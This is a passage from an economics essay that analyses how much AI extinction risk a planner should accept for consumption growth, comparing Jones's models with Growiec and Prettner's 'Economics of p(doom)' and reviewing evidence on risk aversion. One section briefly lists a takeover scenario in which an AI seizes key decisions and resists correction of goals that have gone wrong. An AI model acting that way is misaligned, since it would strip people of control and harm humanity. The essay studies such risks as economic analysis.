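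Jones and Klenow faced this problem because they compared the United States with countries as poor as Malawi. Their main results use log utility, under which average flow utility is positive in every country and at every age. When they tried higher values of γ, they added a constant to everyone's consumption before calculating utility, as if each person had some income that the surveys had missed. The constant was 5% of average US consumption when γ was 1.5 and 20% when γ was 2, round numbers large enough to make expected lifetime utility positive in every country, including Malawi, the hardest case. Average income in Malawi was 1.3% of the US level, so the larger constant is about fifteen times what the average Malawian earned.

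Adding that 20% to Jones's calibration, with v still at 6 for the average American, solves the problem of negative lives, because ū becomes 5 and flow utility reaches zero only when recorded consumption does. The average American with a γ of 2 then accepts a 15% risk for a tenfold rise, instead of 13%. Someone at half the average still accepts 26%, and someone at double the average accepts 8% instead of 6.5%. The results for people near or above the US average therefore change fairly little. For someone at a fiftieth of the average, the acceptable risk is 82%, compared with 52% under plain log utility. That range is too wide to be much use. The higher figure is also doubtful because the added constant makes very poor people almost indifferent to proportional gambles over their income, as if their γ were about 0.2. People close to subsistence, for whom a bad year can mean hunger, seem unlikely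 to feel that way.

Evidence from poor countries would be better than a constant chosen to give the right sign, but there is little of it. Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”*, concede that some of their parameter values imply negative flow utility for some people in the poorest countries. They cite work by Michael Kremer and colleagues, who used what rural Kenyans would give up for clean water to value preventing a child's death at between $769 and $3,006. These values are far below the American figure of $10 million, but they are positive, so these families were giving something up to reduce the risk of death. People whose lives were worse than death would not do that. However, the estimates concern parents' choices about their children, so they are not direct evidence of what an adult would accept for herself.

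The low figures fit the pattern that log utility predicts. Using log utility, Jones and Klenow calculate that the remaining life of a 40-year-old is worth 170 years of consumption in the United States, 53 in India and fewer than 13 in Malawi. So Jones may well be right to infer that people in very poor countries would accept larger risks for a higher income, even if the formulas with γ at 2 or 3 greatly overstate how much larger.

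That doesn't mean a planner should count their deaths as a smaller loss. Jones and Klenow faced the same question when they compared life in Malawi with life in the United States. The United States came out 106 times better off when they valued the years Malawians lose to early death at Malawians' own flow utility, and 796 times better off when they used American flow utility. They used the first method for their main results because it was more conservative, but remarked that its treatment of short lives in very poor countries "seems extreme".

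## When does an upper limit on utility change the answer?

The largest gain in these models is a singularity, in which AI makes consumption infinite. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that no real economy could reach this point, but the case is useful because it shows the highest risk of extinction a planner would accept for consumption alone. If she would not accept a 20% risk for infinite consumption, she would not accept it for any amount of growth.

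When γ is 1 or below, utility has no upper limit. In the simple gamble, δ* = 1 − u₀/u₁. Infinite consumption makes u₁ infinite, so δ* is 100%. A planner with log utility would accept a 99.9% chance of killing everyone for a 0.1% chance of a singularity. Jones calls this "unappealing" and adds that a large literature in economics focuses on values of γ above 1.

### The most risk that consumption can justify

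When γ is above 1, the most the planner can win is the gap between today's flow utility and the ceiling, ū. If people would otherwise stay at today's consumption, c₀, the highest acceptable risk can't be more than

1 − u(c₀)/ū

Flow utility is 6 today, and its ceiling is 7 when γ is 2 and 6.5 when γ is 3. The planner would therefore accept an extinction risk of at most 14% when γ is 2 and 7.7% when γ is 3, even for infinite consumption. These limits are barely higher than the 13% and 7.6% the planner would accept for a tenfold rise in consumption.

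The limit depends on only γ and v, the value of a year of life. With today's consumption set at 1, flow utility equals v and the ceiling is higher by 1/(γ − 1). Dividing that gap by the ceiling gives

1 − u(c₀)/ū = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v)

If v is 9 instead of 6, the limits fall to 10% and 5.3%.

The ordinary growth in Jones's second model lowers the acceptable risk further. If consumption grows at a rate g₀ without AI, today's shortfall below the ceiling shrinks by (γ − 1)g₀ a year. With an effective discount rate r, the average shortfall over the future is today's shortfall multiplied by

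1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r)

A singularity removes the whole shortfall at once, but the planner should count only the part that ordinary growth would have left. Her highest acceptable risk is therefore the earlier limit multiplied by this fraction:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r)

This is Jones's formula for a singularity that doesn't affect death rates. He sets both g₀ and r at 2%, so the fraction is 1/2 when γ is 2 and 1/3 when γ is 3. The highest acceptable risks are then 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1%, and 1/13 × 1/3, or 2.6%. For 10% growth they were 4.9% and 1.9%, about 70% of the risks that infinite consumption would justify.

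### A ceiling too high to matter

Bounded utility doesn't by itself make a planner cautious. When γ is 1.01, utility has a ceiling, yet Jones finds that the planner would accept a 93% risk of extinction for a singularity. The ceiling is 6 + 1/0.01, or 106, so people today have less than 6% of the highest possible flow utility, and the planner still has much to gain.

| γ | Share of the ceiling reached today | Limit if consumption would otherwise stay constant | δ* for a singularity, with 2% growth otherwise | δ* for 10% growth, with 2% growth otherwise |
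|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 5.7% | 94% | 93% | 35% |
| 1.1 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 57% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 25% | 17% | 10% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 92% | 7.7% | 2.6% | 1.9% |

Jones reports the last two columns for γ at 1.01, 2 and 3, and the other figures follow from his formulas. Most of the change happens as γ rises from 1 to 2. The limit in the third column stays below 10% only if people today already have at least 90% of the highest possible flow utility. When v is 6, that requires a γ of at least 2.5. With γ at 1.33, the planner could still accept a one-in-three risk.

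A high upper limit on utility is also very hard to approach. The next table applies the rule for the simple gamble to larger and larger increases in consumption from the US average.

| γ | 10 times today | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 91% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 1 | 28% | 54% | 70% | 100% |
| 1.01 | 28% | 53% | 68% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 24% | 25% | 25% |
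| 2 | 13% | 14% | 14% | 14% |

With γ at 1.01, consumption would have to rise about 10³⁰-fold to close half the gap between current utility and its ceiling. For increases up to a millionfold, a planner with this γ makes almost the same choices as one with log utility, which has no ceiling. With γ at 2, a tenfold increase closes 90% of the gap. Whether utility is mathematically bounded therefore matters little for any gain that AI could plausibly bring. The ceiling changes the answer only if people are already close to it or if AI would soon bring them close.

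### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in the April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, find much lower acceptable risks than Jones does, although they use the same family of utility functions. They split the path to extinction into four events, each with its own probability:

- p₁: an AI arrives that does every economically valuable task better than people.
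- p₂: it takes over the important decisions.
- p₃: its goals conflict with human welfare from the start.
- p₄: its goals are good at first but later go wrong, and it resists correction.

The total probability of extinction is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. If each of the four is 50%, the total is 19%.

Growiec and Prettner offer such numbers only as illustrations, and ask how much risk a planner should tolerate. As in Jones's models, the planner can't have the gains without the danger. Growth explodes only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. In their simplest comparison, consumption grows at 1.75% a year without a takeover. With a takeover, everybody dies immediately with probability p₃, and otherwise consumption grows much faster forever. p₃ plays the same role as δ in Jones's second model.

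If growth after a takeover is 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3%, she tolerates a risk of 45% under log utility, 0.28% when γ is 1.5 and about 0.001% when γ is 2. (The middle figure appears once in the paper as 0.0028%, but the table gives a probability of 0.0028, which equals the 0.28% used in the later discussion.) When γ is 0.7, she accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Consumption never becomes infinite, but utility grows faster than she discounts it, so its total over all future years is infinite.

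Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 a realistic value for γ. They also include values of 1 and below, partly because a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, who may be unusually willing to gamble, could decide for everyone.

With γ at 2, Jones's planner accepts 7.1% for a singularity, about 6,000 times the risk that Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts for 30% growth. Risk aversion can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both. Most of it comes from where they put the zero of the utility scale. Their function is

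u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum that keeps a person alive. Utility is zero at C = 1, the same as for death, and its ceiling is 1/(γ − 1).

The paper doesn't state today's consumption, C, but its results imply a value. When γ is 2, flow utility starts at 1 − 1/C. Averaged over the future at a 3% discount rate, the shortfall below the ceiling is 0.632/C with growth of 1.75% and 0.091/C with growth of 30%. The highest acceptable risk is approximately the difference, 0.54/C. The paper's table gives this risk as 0.0000115, so C is about 47,000. The results for log utility and for γ at 1.5 imply the same number.

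By this arithmetic, people today consume 47,000 times what they need to survive. When γ is 2, v equals C − 1, so a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's calibration. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is almost $1.9 billion, so she would pay $400 to avoid a 1 in 4.7 million chance of losing one year of life. She already has 99.998% of the highest possible flow utility, which is why the planner would not accept the risk for any amount of growth.

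Keeping Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but choosing the zero point so that v is 6 gives very different results.

| γ | Value of a year of life implied by their results (years of consumption) | Highest acceptable risk in their table | Highest acceptable risk if v is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 432 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

They also ask how soon extinction could come if it were certain to follow a takeover. With 30% growth, a 3% discount rate and γ at 1.5, the planner accepts the deal only if humanity has at least 196 years left. With v at 6, she would accept about 63 years. The paper concludes that a realistically risk-averse planner should avoid this kind of AI unless it is almost completely safe. That conclusion therefore depends on a value of life far above any found in the evidence on what people pay for safety.

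Jones's calibration values some poor people's lives below zero, and setting zero utility at subsistence avoids this. But with γ at 2, no single zero point can both match Americans' behaviour and give poor people's lives a positive value. If utility were zero at a fiftieth of the US average, about the living standard of the least developed countries, v would be 49. The value of a statistical life for an American with 40 years left would then be about $78 million, nearly eight times Jones's figure. The highest acceptable risk for 30% growth would be 1.1%.

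### Why decision theorists want a ceiling

The usual theoretical argument for bounded utility starts with the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it comes up heads, and pays $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 if on the second, $4 if on the third, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible endings adds 50 cents to the expected payout, so a player who cared only about the expected payout would pay any price to play. Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century solution was log utility, which makes the game worth only a modest sum.

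As *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) explains, Karl Menger showed in 1934 that log utility solves only this version, because expected log utility is also infinite if the prizes grow fast enough. Suppose an AI had a one-in-two chance of multiplying consumption by e², a one-in-four chance of multiplying it by e⁴, a one-in-eight chance of e⁸, and so on. Each possibility would add 1 to expected log utility, so the total would be infinite. Menger concluded that utility has to be bounded. According to *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019), Kenneth Arrow proved in 1970 that any utility function that meets the conditions of the expected utility theorem must have an upper and a lower bound.

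Finite prizes cause trouble too, in a problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks a woman for her wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. She thinks he is almost certainly lying, but if her utility is unbounded, he can always name a reward big enough to outweigh her doubts. Similarly, a planner with log utility would accept a 99% risk of extinction if the AI could multiply consumption by 10²⁵⁸. With γ at 2, she would accept no more than 14%, however large the promised gain.

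*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) rejects the demand for a ceiling on utility. Wealth is itself limited, so any wealth people could actually have gives finite utility, even if the function has no upper limit. This is a good reason to ignore the 100% result for log utility, but it doesn't make the log planner cautious, since she still accepts a risk of about 36% for 10% growth. Ignoring very unlikely outcomes, which some philosophers recommend as an alternative to bounded utility, wouldn't make her cautious either, because the large gains for which she accepts large risks are quite likely.

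### What a ceiling costs

Bounded utility has strange consequences of its own. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a chance of a hundred years, with the probability again reduced by a tenth of a percent, and so on. Each exchange looks worthwhile. After 50,000 of them, she dies that night, having been left with less than one chance in 10²¹ of an unimaginably long life.

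Someone who would accept every exchange has to prefer the final ticket to the first, if they agree that a series of improvements must end in something better than it began with. Beckstead and Thomas call such a view "reckless". A "timid" view avoids this conclusion because, at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for even a slightly lower probability of winning it. In expected value theory, a view is timid if value has an upper bound and reckless if it doesn't. The only other way to avoid the conclusion is to deny that "better than" carries over from one exchange to the next.

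With γ at 2, the planner is timid about consumption. If people already had 1,000 times today's consumption, flow utility would be 6.999 out of a maximum of 7, and she would refuse a risk of extinction above 1 in 7,000 even for infinite wealth. She would still take the extra consumption if it carried no risk, but she regards the gain as too small to risk lives for. That seems reasonable if extra consumption means more of what people already have, but it is harder to accept if great wealth would allow kinds of life that nobody today can picture.

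Beckstead and Thomas use an example about saving lives to show that timidity is hard to defend. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. In a new version, the winning ticket saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the rest of the time. The new version seems clearly better, since at worst it saves one fewer person, and that is unlikely. Repeating the change 1,000 times gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and no chance of saving anyone otherwise. A timid planner may have to say that this is no better than the original raffle, although every step looked like an improvement.

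They also object that a ceiling on total value could make the importance of helping people here depend on events far away. If enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, the total might already be near its maximum, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing.

The ceiling in Jones's models avoids both problems because it applies to each person's flow utility, not to total utility. Ten times as many people with the same consumption are worth ten times as much, and nobody's life matters less because others are doing well. For the same reason, the ceiling does not restrain a planner who is offered extra people or years of life instead of extra consumption.

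### Where should the ceiling be?

A more practical objection is that nobody has observed the ceiling. Jones calculates it by assuming that γ stays the same however rich people become. If γ were instead 2 up to ten times today's consumption and 1 beyond that, the utility curve would continue smoothly but have no ceiling, and we could not detect the difference from people's present behaviour. The highest acceptable risk for a tenfold rise in consumption would still be 13%. For a thousandfold rise it would be 18% instead of 14%, for a millionfold rise 25%, and for a singularity 100%.

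The uncertainty is therefore much greater for a singularity than for tenfold or hundredfold gains. Jones's finding that "even infinite consumption" justifies only a small risk depends on the shape of utility at levels of wealth no one has experienced. His results for 10% growth depend on it much less, because discounting gives most of the weight to the next century or so, and a planner with γ at 2 gets most of the possible gain by the time consumption is ten times higher.

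Beckstead and Thomas argue that if a planner is unsure whether utility has a ceiling and handles that uncertainty by taking expected utilities, giving any weight to a reckless view makes her reckless too. Suppose she gives 99% weight to γ = 2 and 1% to log utility, with both scaled to match at today's consumption. A singularity then has infinite expected utility, so she should accept any extinction risk short of certainty. But for a finite gain, such as a millionfold increase in consumption, she would accept a risk of only 15.8%, slightly more than the 14.3% she would accept if she were sure that γ was 2.

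### There is no floor

These utility functions have an upper limit but no lower limit. When γ is 2, flow utility is 6 at average US consumption, −993 at a thousandth of that, and 0 after extinction. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of leaving consumption unchanged and a 1% chance of cutting it to a thousandth of its current level without killing anyone. Expected flow utility is then about −4, so the planner would prefer certain extinction. This case doesn't arise in Jones's models, because consumption in them doesn't fall.

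The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed that when utility has no floor, a possible fall in consumption can make the expected loss infinite. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) considered disasters whose probability has a "fat tail", meaning that it declines only slowly as the disasters get worse. He argued that people who learn about the climate from limited data can't rule out such a tail. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe in which consumption falls to a half with probability 1/2, to a quarter with probability 1/4, to an eighth with probability 1/8, and so on. With γ at 2, these outcomes contribute −2, −4, −8 and so on to utility. Each contribution times its probability is −1, so, as in a St Petersburg game with losses instead of gains, the sum is infinite, and it stays infinite however rare the catastrophe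 is.

Weitzman called his result the dismal theorem. As the Yale economist William Nordhaus summarises it, with fat tails and strong risk aversion, expected utility or expected marginal utility may not exist, in which case standard cost-benefit analysis can't be applied. A planner who took the result literally would give up almost everything she had to make the catastrophe slightly less likely.

Weitzman's remedy was to limit how bad the worst outcome could be. In an earlier version of the argument, *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (Weitzman 2007), he compared a society that might lose its civilisation to a person who pays to reduce her risk of death. A quantity like the value of a statistical life then sets a lower limit on utility, which makes the expected loss finite. But the loss grows without bound as that value rises, and nobody knows what value to put on a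 civilisation.

Nordhaus replied that people don't behave as though catastrophes were infinitely bad. In one of his examples (in Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*), the theorem implies that the world would pay $10 trillion to prevent a 1 in 100 billion chance of an asteroid strike, when it was spending perhaps $4 million a year on tracking dangerous asteroids. At $10 million a life, removing a risk of that size for 8 billion people would be worth about $800,000. Weitzman (2011) told his critics that he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. His warning that rare disasters can dominate the calculation holds even if the loss is finite, but how much they dominate it depends on where the floor is.

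*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) applies the lack of a lower limit on utility to AI. A household can pay a fixed cost to veto the technology, and it fears a singularity in which its own consumption falls while other people collect the gains. As γ rises, the utility lost from that fall grows without limit relative to the utility gained from a good singularity, so a sufficiently risk-averse household vetoes the technology. If financial markets let the household insure fully, its consumption is the same in both cases and this reason for the veto disappears.

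The paper sets the utility of extinction at zero but doesn't add the constant ū, so with γ above 1 every life has negative utility and extinction counts as an improvement. The paper calls this conservative, because it makes the household less inclined to veto. The veto therefore comes entirely from the fear of becoming poorer, and the result can't be used to judge how much extinction risk the household should accept.

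In Growiec and Prettner's model, people die if consumption falls below subsistence, so utility has a floor at zero. With γ above 1, it is bounded at both ends, as Arrow's theorem requires. As with Weitzman's remedy, the answer then depends on where the floor is set. With γ at 2, raising the floor from 1/47,000 of today's consumption to the one-seventh that Jones's calibration implies increases the highest acceptable risk from 0.001% to 7.8%.

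## Which degree of risk aversion does the evidence support?

If AI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year, the planner in Jones's second model would accept a 36% risk of extinction with γ at 1 but only 4.9% with γ at 2. Economists have estimated γ for decades without agreeing on a value, partly because the standard model uses it to describe several things at once. It determines how quickly extra consumption loses value, how much people dislike gambles over income, how readily they move spending from one year to another, and how much more they pay for safety as they get richer. If the model were right, estimates of γ from all these kinds of behaviour would agree.

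### Hours of work

Chetty's labour-supply method needs no data on gambles. Suppose a woman lives entirely on her wages and her hourly pay rises by 1%. Each hour of work now buys 1% more, which is a reason to work longer. But if she keeps the same hours, she also consumes 1% more, so each extra dollar is worth γ% less to her. The value of an hour's work therefore changes by (1 − γ)%, and she works more if γ is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

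Accounting for income from capital allows a slightly higher γ. In the United States as a whole, capital income is about half of labour income, so a 1% wage rise increases total income by only two-thirds of a percent. If hours worked then stay the same, γ is 1.5.

Chetty applied a general version of this reasoning to 33 sets of estimates of how people's hours, employment or earnings respond to wages, taxes and unearned income. The average γ was 0.71, with a range of 0.15 to 1.78. The method would understate γ if consumption were worth more when people work, for instance because they need a car and lunches out. People might then keep working as wages rose even if extra money was losing its value quickly. To put a limit on the size of this effect, Chetty used evidence that consumption falls by less than 10% when people lose their jobs. Allowing for a drop of up to 15% raised the average γ to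 0.97. A γ above 2 would require people to cut their hours more sharply after a pay rise than in any of the 33 sets of estimates. In the published version, *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (2006), the average γ is about 1.

These results measure how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more, which matters most for the gain side of the AI gamble. But γ also measures risk aversion only if expected utility theory is correct, which Chetty doubted. Studies of investment and insurance had found much more risk aversion than a γ of 2 can explain, so he concluded that something else must also make people cautious.

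### Spending now or later

Saving behaviour points to a higher γ. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution measures how strongly people shift consumption from the present to the future when interest rates rise. If it is 0.5, a rise of one percentage point in the real interest rate makes their consumption grow half a percentage point faster each year. In the standard model this elasticity is 1/γ, because a higher γ means extra consumption loses its value faster, so people prefer to spread their spending more evenly and respond less to interest rates.

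Studies of aggregate consumption, such as Robert Hall's in 1988, typically find an elasticity close to zero, which would make γ very large. Models built to match growth and business cycles typically need an elasticity close to 1. Guvenen's *Reconciling Conflicting Evidence on the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution* explains the conflict by differences between households. Aggregate consumption mainly reflects the majority of households, who own no stocks, while saving and investment mainly reflect the wealthy minority, who shift their spending over time more readily.

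Havranek (2013), in *Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, examined 2,735 estimates of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution from 169 studies. Researchers had underreported negative and insignificant results, which raised the average estimate by about 0.5. After correction, the average was zero in aggregate data and 0.3 to 0.4 for asset holders in household data. The figures for asset holders imply a γ between 2.5 and 3.3. Log utility needs an elasticity of 1, but Havranek found values above 0.8 inconsistent with most of the evidence. The study appeared in 2015 as *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*.

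One weakness of these estimates is that interest rates don't move at random. An approaching recession, for example, could lower interest rates and also make people save more. *A Tax-Based Estimate of the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution*, by Jonathan Gruber, uses differences in taxes to address this problem. According to Jones, it finds an elasticity above 1, which implies a γ below 1. More studies support the traditional view that γ is well above 1, but Gruber's method is arguably better at isolating cause and effect.

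### Stocks and insurance

The highest estimates come from financial markets. Shares have earned much more than safe bonds over the long run, although aggregate consumption is fairly stable. If investors don't buy more shares because they dislike risk to their consumption, their γ must be very high.

Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer γ from how people trade present against future consumption. They used only studies that estimate risk aversion separately from substitution over time. In their 2022 draft, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, the median estimate was 1.3 in economics journals and 18 in finance journals. Selective reporting had inflated the averages about sevenfold. After correction, the mean was 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance, depending on the correction method.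 They sorted most of the studies by journal, so the gap between economics and finance partly reflects the different questions the two fields ask. Economists most often set γ to 10 in their models, but few of the estimates support that value.

Choices about insurance and small bets can imply values of γ that nobody believes. Suppose a person with $40,000 to spend turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. Expected utility theory can explain the refusal only if γ is above about 36. A person with that γ would also turn down an even chance of losing $800 or winning any amount of money, however large. Matthew Rabin made this argument in general form, and it suggests that people have some reason to avoid small losses besides the falling marginal value of money.

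Rabin's objection applies less to the job survey described earlier, because its stakes were a large part of lifetime income. Most respondents' choices imply a γ above 2. The question was hypothetical, but the answers conflict with the evidence from hours of work. If people dislike risk more than the falling value of extra money can explain, a planner has to decide whether to respect that dislike or treat it as a mistake.

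### What richer people pay for safety

The standard model also predicts how the value of a year of life should change with consumption. In dollars, that value is u(c)/u′(c). A 1% rise in consumption adds 1% of u′(c)c to flow utility. Since flow utility is v times u′(c)c, it rises by 1/v percent. Marginal utility falls by γ%. The dollar value of a year therefore rises by about

γ + 1/v

percent for each 1% rise in consumption. Economists call this the income elasticity of the value of life, treating income and consumption as moving together. With v at 6, it should be about 1.2 under log utility, 2.2 when γ is 2 and 3.2 when γ is 3.

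*The Value of a Statistical Life* (Kaplow 2005) showed that the evidence conflicts with these predictions. The elasticity estimated from labour and product markets is only 0.5 to 0.6. A 2003 review by Viscusi and Aldy, which Jones cites, also found an elasticity below 1 across studies. If v is 6, subtracting 1/6 from Kaplow's range gives a γ of about 0.3 to 0.4. This is far below the values of 1 or more that economists usually assume, and also below the average from labour supply.

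Taken literally, such a low γ would mean that Jones's planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for 10% growth. She would do so whenever γ is 0.8 or less, because flow utility then eventually grows at least as fast as she discounts it. Someone with nothing to eat would also still have most of the average American's flow utility, as with the γ of 0.5 considered earlier. It is more likely that the elasticities are too low or the formula is wrong than that people value their lives this way.

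Measurement problems could account for part of the gap. A worker's pay in one year is a poor guide to what she consumes over her life, and temporary variation in pay lowers the measured elasticity. But three-quarters of the variation in pay would have to be temporary or due to measurement error to reduce a true elasticity of 2.2 to 0.55. Rich people also save a larger share of their income, so consumption rises proportionally less than pay. Correcting for that would raise the elasticity with respect to consumption, though probably not to 2.

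Studies that follow the value of life over time give a different answer. Jones cites two, Costa and Kahn (2004) and Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2000), which find that the value of life rises roughly twice as fast as income. If v was 6 throughout, that implies a γ of about 1.8. These studies are closer to the question about AI, in which a whole society gets richer. But workplaces, knowledge about dangers and attitudes to safety also change over decades, and it is easy to mistake their effects for the effect of income.

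### What rising health spending implies

Hall and Jones (2007) offered indirect evidence that the value of life rises faster than consumption. If it does, health should take a growing share of people's spending as they get richer. Jones reported in *Life and Growth* that health spending rose as a share of the economy between 1970 and 2006 in all 19 rich countries with data for both years. Health's share of American research spending rose from about 7% in 1960 to 25% in 2007.

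Jones's model gives a more exact condition. The best ratio of life-saving effort to effort spent on ordinary consumption is the product of three things:

- the death rate that such effort can still reduce,
- the percentage by which that rate falls when life-saving spending rises by 1%,
- the value of a life, measured in years of consumption.

As spending lowers the death rate, there are fewer deaths left to prevent, which reduces the ratio. The ratio keeps rising in the long run only if the value of a life increases fast enough to outweigh this. Between 1960 and 2007, age-adjusted American death rates fell by 1.2% a year while real health spending rose by 4.1% a year. Even if the spending caused the whole decline, a 1% rise in spending lowered mortality by only about 0.29%. With that figure, γ has to be above roughly 1.3 for the ratio to keep rising.

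The evidence from health spending is suggestive at best. Better treatments or wider insurance could have raised spending even if γ were below 1, and Jones accepts that other explanations are possible. He also discusses a study by Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, which used oil price changes to isolate the effect of local income in the southern United States. It found that a 1% rise in income increased hospital spending by only 0.7%. Jones replies that those income changes were temporary and local, so people might have smoothed their spending, and the choice of insurance plans might not have changed. Even if his explanation of health spending is right, a γ of 1.3 is closer to 1 (log utility) than to 2.

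The table applies the figures from each kind of evidence to Jones's second model, with v at 6 and growth at 10% with AI and 2% without it. The acceptable risks are calculated from his formulas and are not taken from the cited studies.

| Evidence | Implied γ | Highest acceptable risk, δ* |
|---|---|---|
| Value of life rises by 0.5–0.6% per 1% of income | 0.3–0.4 | any risk short of certainty |
| Labour supply, average | 0.71 | any risk short of certainty |
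| Labour supply, average if work makes consumption more valuable | 0.97 | 41% |
| Rising health spending | above 1.3 | below 15% |
| Value of life rises twice as fast as income | 1.8 | 6% |
| Labour supply, upper limit | 2 | 4.9% |
| Saving by asset holders | 2.5–3.3 | 1.5–2.9% |
| Finance studies, after correction | 2–7 | 0.3–4.9% |

Averaging the rows would be a mistake because they measure different things. The labour supply rows measure how the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more, while the asset holder row measures how people time their consumption. Economists can treat them as rival estimates of γ only if they assume that one number governs both.

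### Separating risk from time

Economists can use preferences developed by Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin to describe attitudes to risk and attitudes to timing with separate numbers. Elminejad and colleagues point out that the average γ of 1 they find in economics research doesn't justify log utility, because log utility also needs an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1. Havranek estimates that elasticity at around one-third.

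This makes a large difference in Jones's second model, where the gains from AI arrive gradually. The calculation has two steps. First, replace each growth path with the constant level of consumption that the planner would find equally good. Then use γ to evaluate the gamble between that constant level and death. If the elasticity of substitution is 1/s, growth at a rate g with an effective discount rate r is as good as a constant consumption of

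(1 + (s − 1)g/r)^(1/(s−1))

times today's level, or e^(g/r) when s is 1. With an elasticity of 1, growth of 10% for ever is as good as having 148 times today's consumption from now on. With an elasticity of one-third, it is only as good as having 3.3 times today's consumption. The planner gives much more weight to the early years, when people are not yet much richer. For growth of 2%, the equivalent levels are 2.7 and 1.7.

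Combining these levels with Jones's calibration gives the following acceptable risks.

| γ | Elasticity of substitution 1 | Elasticity 1/2 | Elasticity 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 14% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

Along the diagonal from 36% to 1.9%, a single number sets both risk aversion and the elasticity, and the values match Jones's results. The estimates from the two meta-analyses, a γ of 1 and an elasticity of one-third, correspond to the top right corner, where the acceptable risk is 9%, a quarter of the figure for log utility. A planner can therefore have the low risk aversion that economics studies support and still refuse a 10% risk of extinction.

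This calculation treats ordinary deaths as part of the discount rate, which is a simplification when people care about risk and timing in different ways. It also applies only to gains that arrive over time. If AI raised consumption tenfold immediately and permanently, the elasticity of substitution would not matter, and a planner with γ = 1 would still accept a 28% risk. All the growth also arrives immediately in Jones's first model, so the 33% figure for log utility doesn't change.

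### Gambling with life itself

Even when attitudes to risk and timing are separated, γ measures attitudes to gambles over consumption. In Jones's models, only v reflects people's fear of death, and the harm from a risk is proportional to its probability.

People might be averse to gambles over life itself, for instance preferring 20 more years for certain to an even chance of 40 years or none. A planner with constant consumption and no discounting would be indifferent between the two. One way to model this caution is to maximize the expected square root of lifetime utility instead of expected lifetime utility. The planner would then accept an even chance of immediate death only if survival brought at least four times as many years, instead of twice as many.

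With 10% growth, this lowers the acceptable risk fairly little, from 36% to 29% under log utility and from 4.9% to 4.4% with γ at 2, if today's flow utility is set to match what people actually pay to avoid small risks. People who dislike gambling with their lives would pay more to avoid those risks too. With the square root, they would pay twice as much for any given flow utility, so matching their actual payments means lowering today's flow utility from 6 to 3. If it stays at 6, the acceptable risks fall to 20% and 2.5%.

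The evidence on the value of a statistical life therefore already reflects much of people's aversion to risking death. For very small gains from AI, it reflects all of that aversion, and the acceptable risk is still the percentage gain in consumption divided by v. But we can't tell from this evidence, or from any estimate of γ, whether people's caution changes in some other way when the risks are much larger.

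### One person's death and everyone's

*The Economics of p(doom)* has a related problem. Its utility function assumes that the parameter for how evenly people like to spread consumption over time also determines how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Growiec and Prettner call this "uncharted territory" and ask readers to treat their results with caution.

They also suggest that people may be willing to take larger risks with their own lives than with the survival of humanity. A person who dies can leave children behind, but nobody is left after extinction. They cite Robson and Samuelson's argument that natural selection favours more caution about risks that strike everyone together than about equal risks that strike individuals separately. This could explain why many people regard extinction as worse than the same number of separate deaths, although it doesn't settle whether a planner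 should do the same.

Growiec and Prettner propose to represent any extra aversion to extinction by a higher discount rate, but this doesn't work for an immediate, one-time risk. With γ at 2 and growth of 30%, raising the discount rate from 0.2% to 5% makes their planner tolerate about six times as much extinction risk, when extra aversion should make her tolerate less. A higher discount rate shrinks the value of the whole future, and therefore the loss from extinction. It also gives relatively more weight to the early years, before ordinary growth has caught up with some of the gains from AI.

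A survey could avoid γ by asking people to choose between ordinary growth and much faster growth with a stated chance that everyone dies. Varying that chance, as the survey about jobs varied the pay cut, would show the highest risk each person accepts. A 10% risk would be especially informative because a planner with log utility would accept it and one with γ = 2 would not. The survey would have to specify who gets the gains and whether AI also lengthens lives. Otherwise, a respondent might refuse because she expects other people to get the money, rather than because extra consumption is worth little to her.

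## What if AI also makes people live longer?

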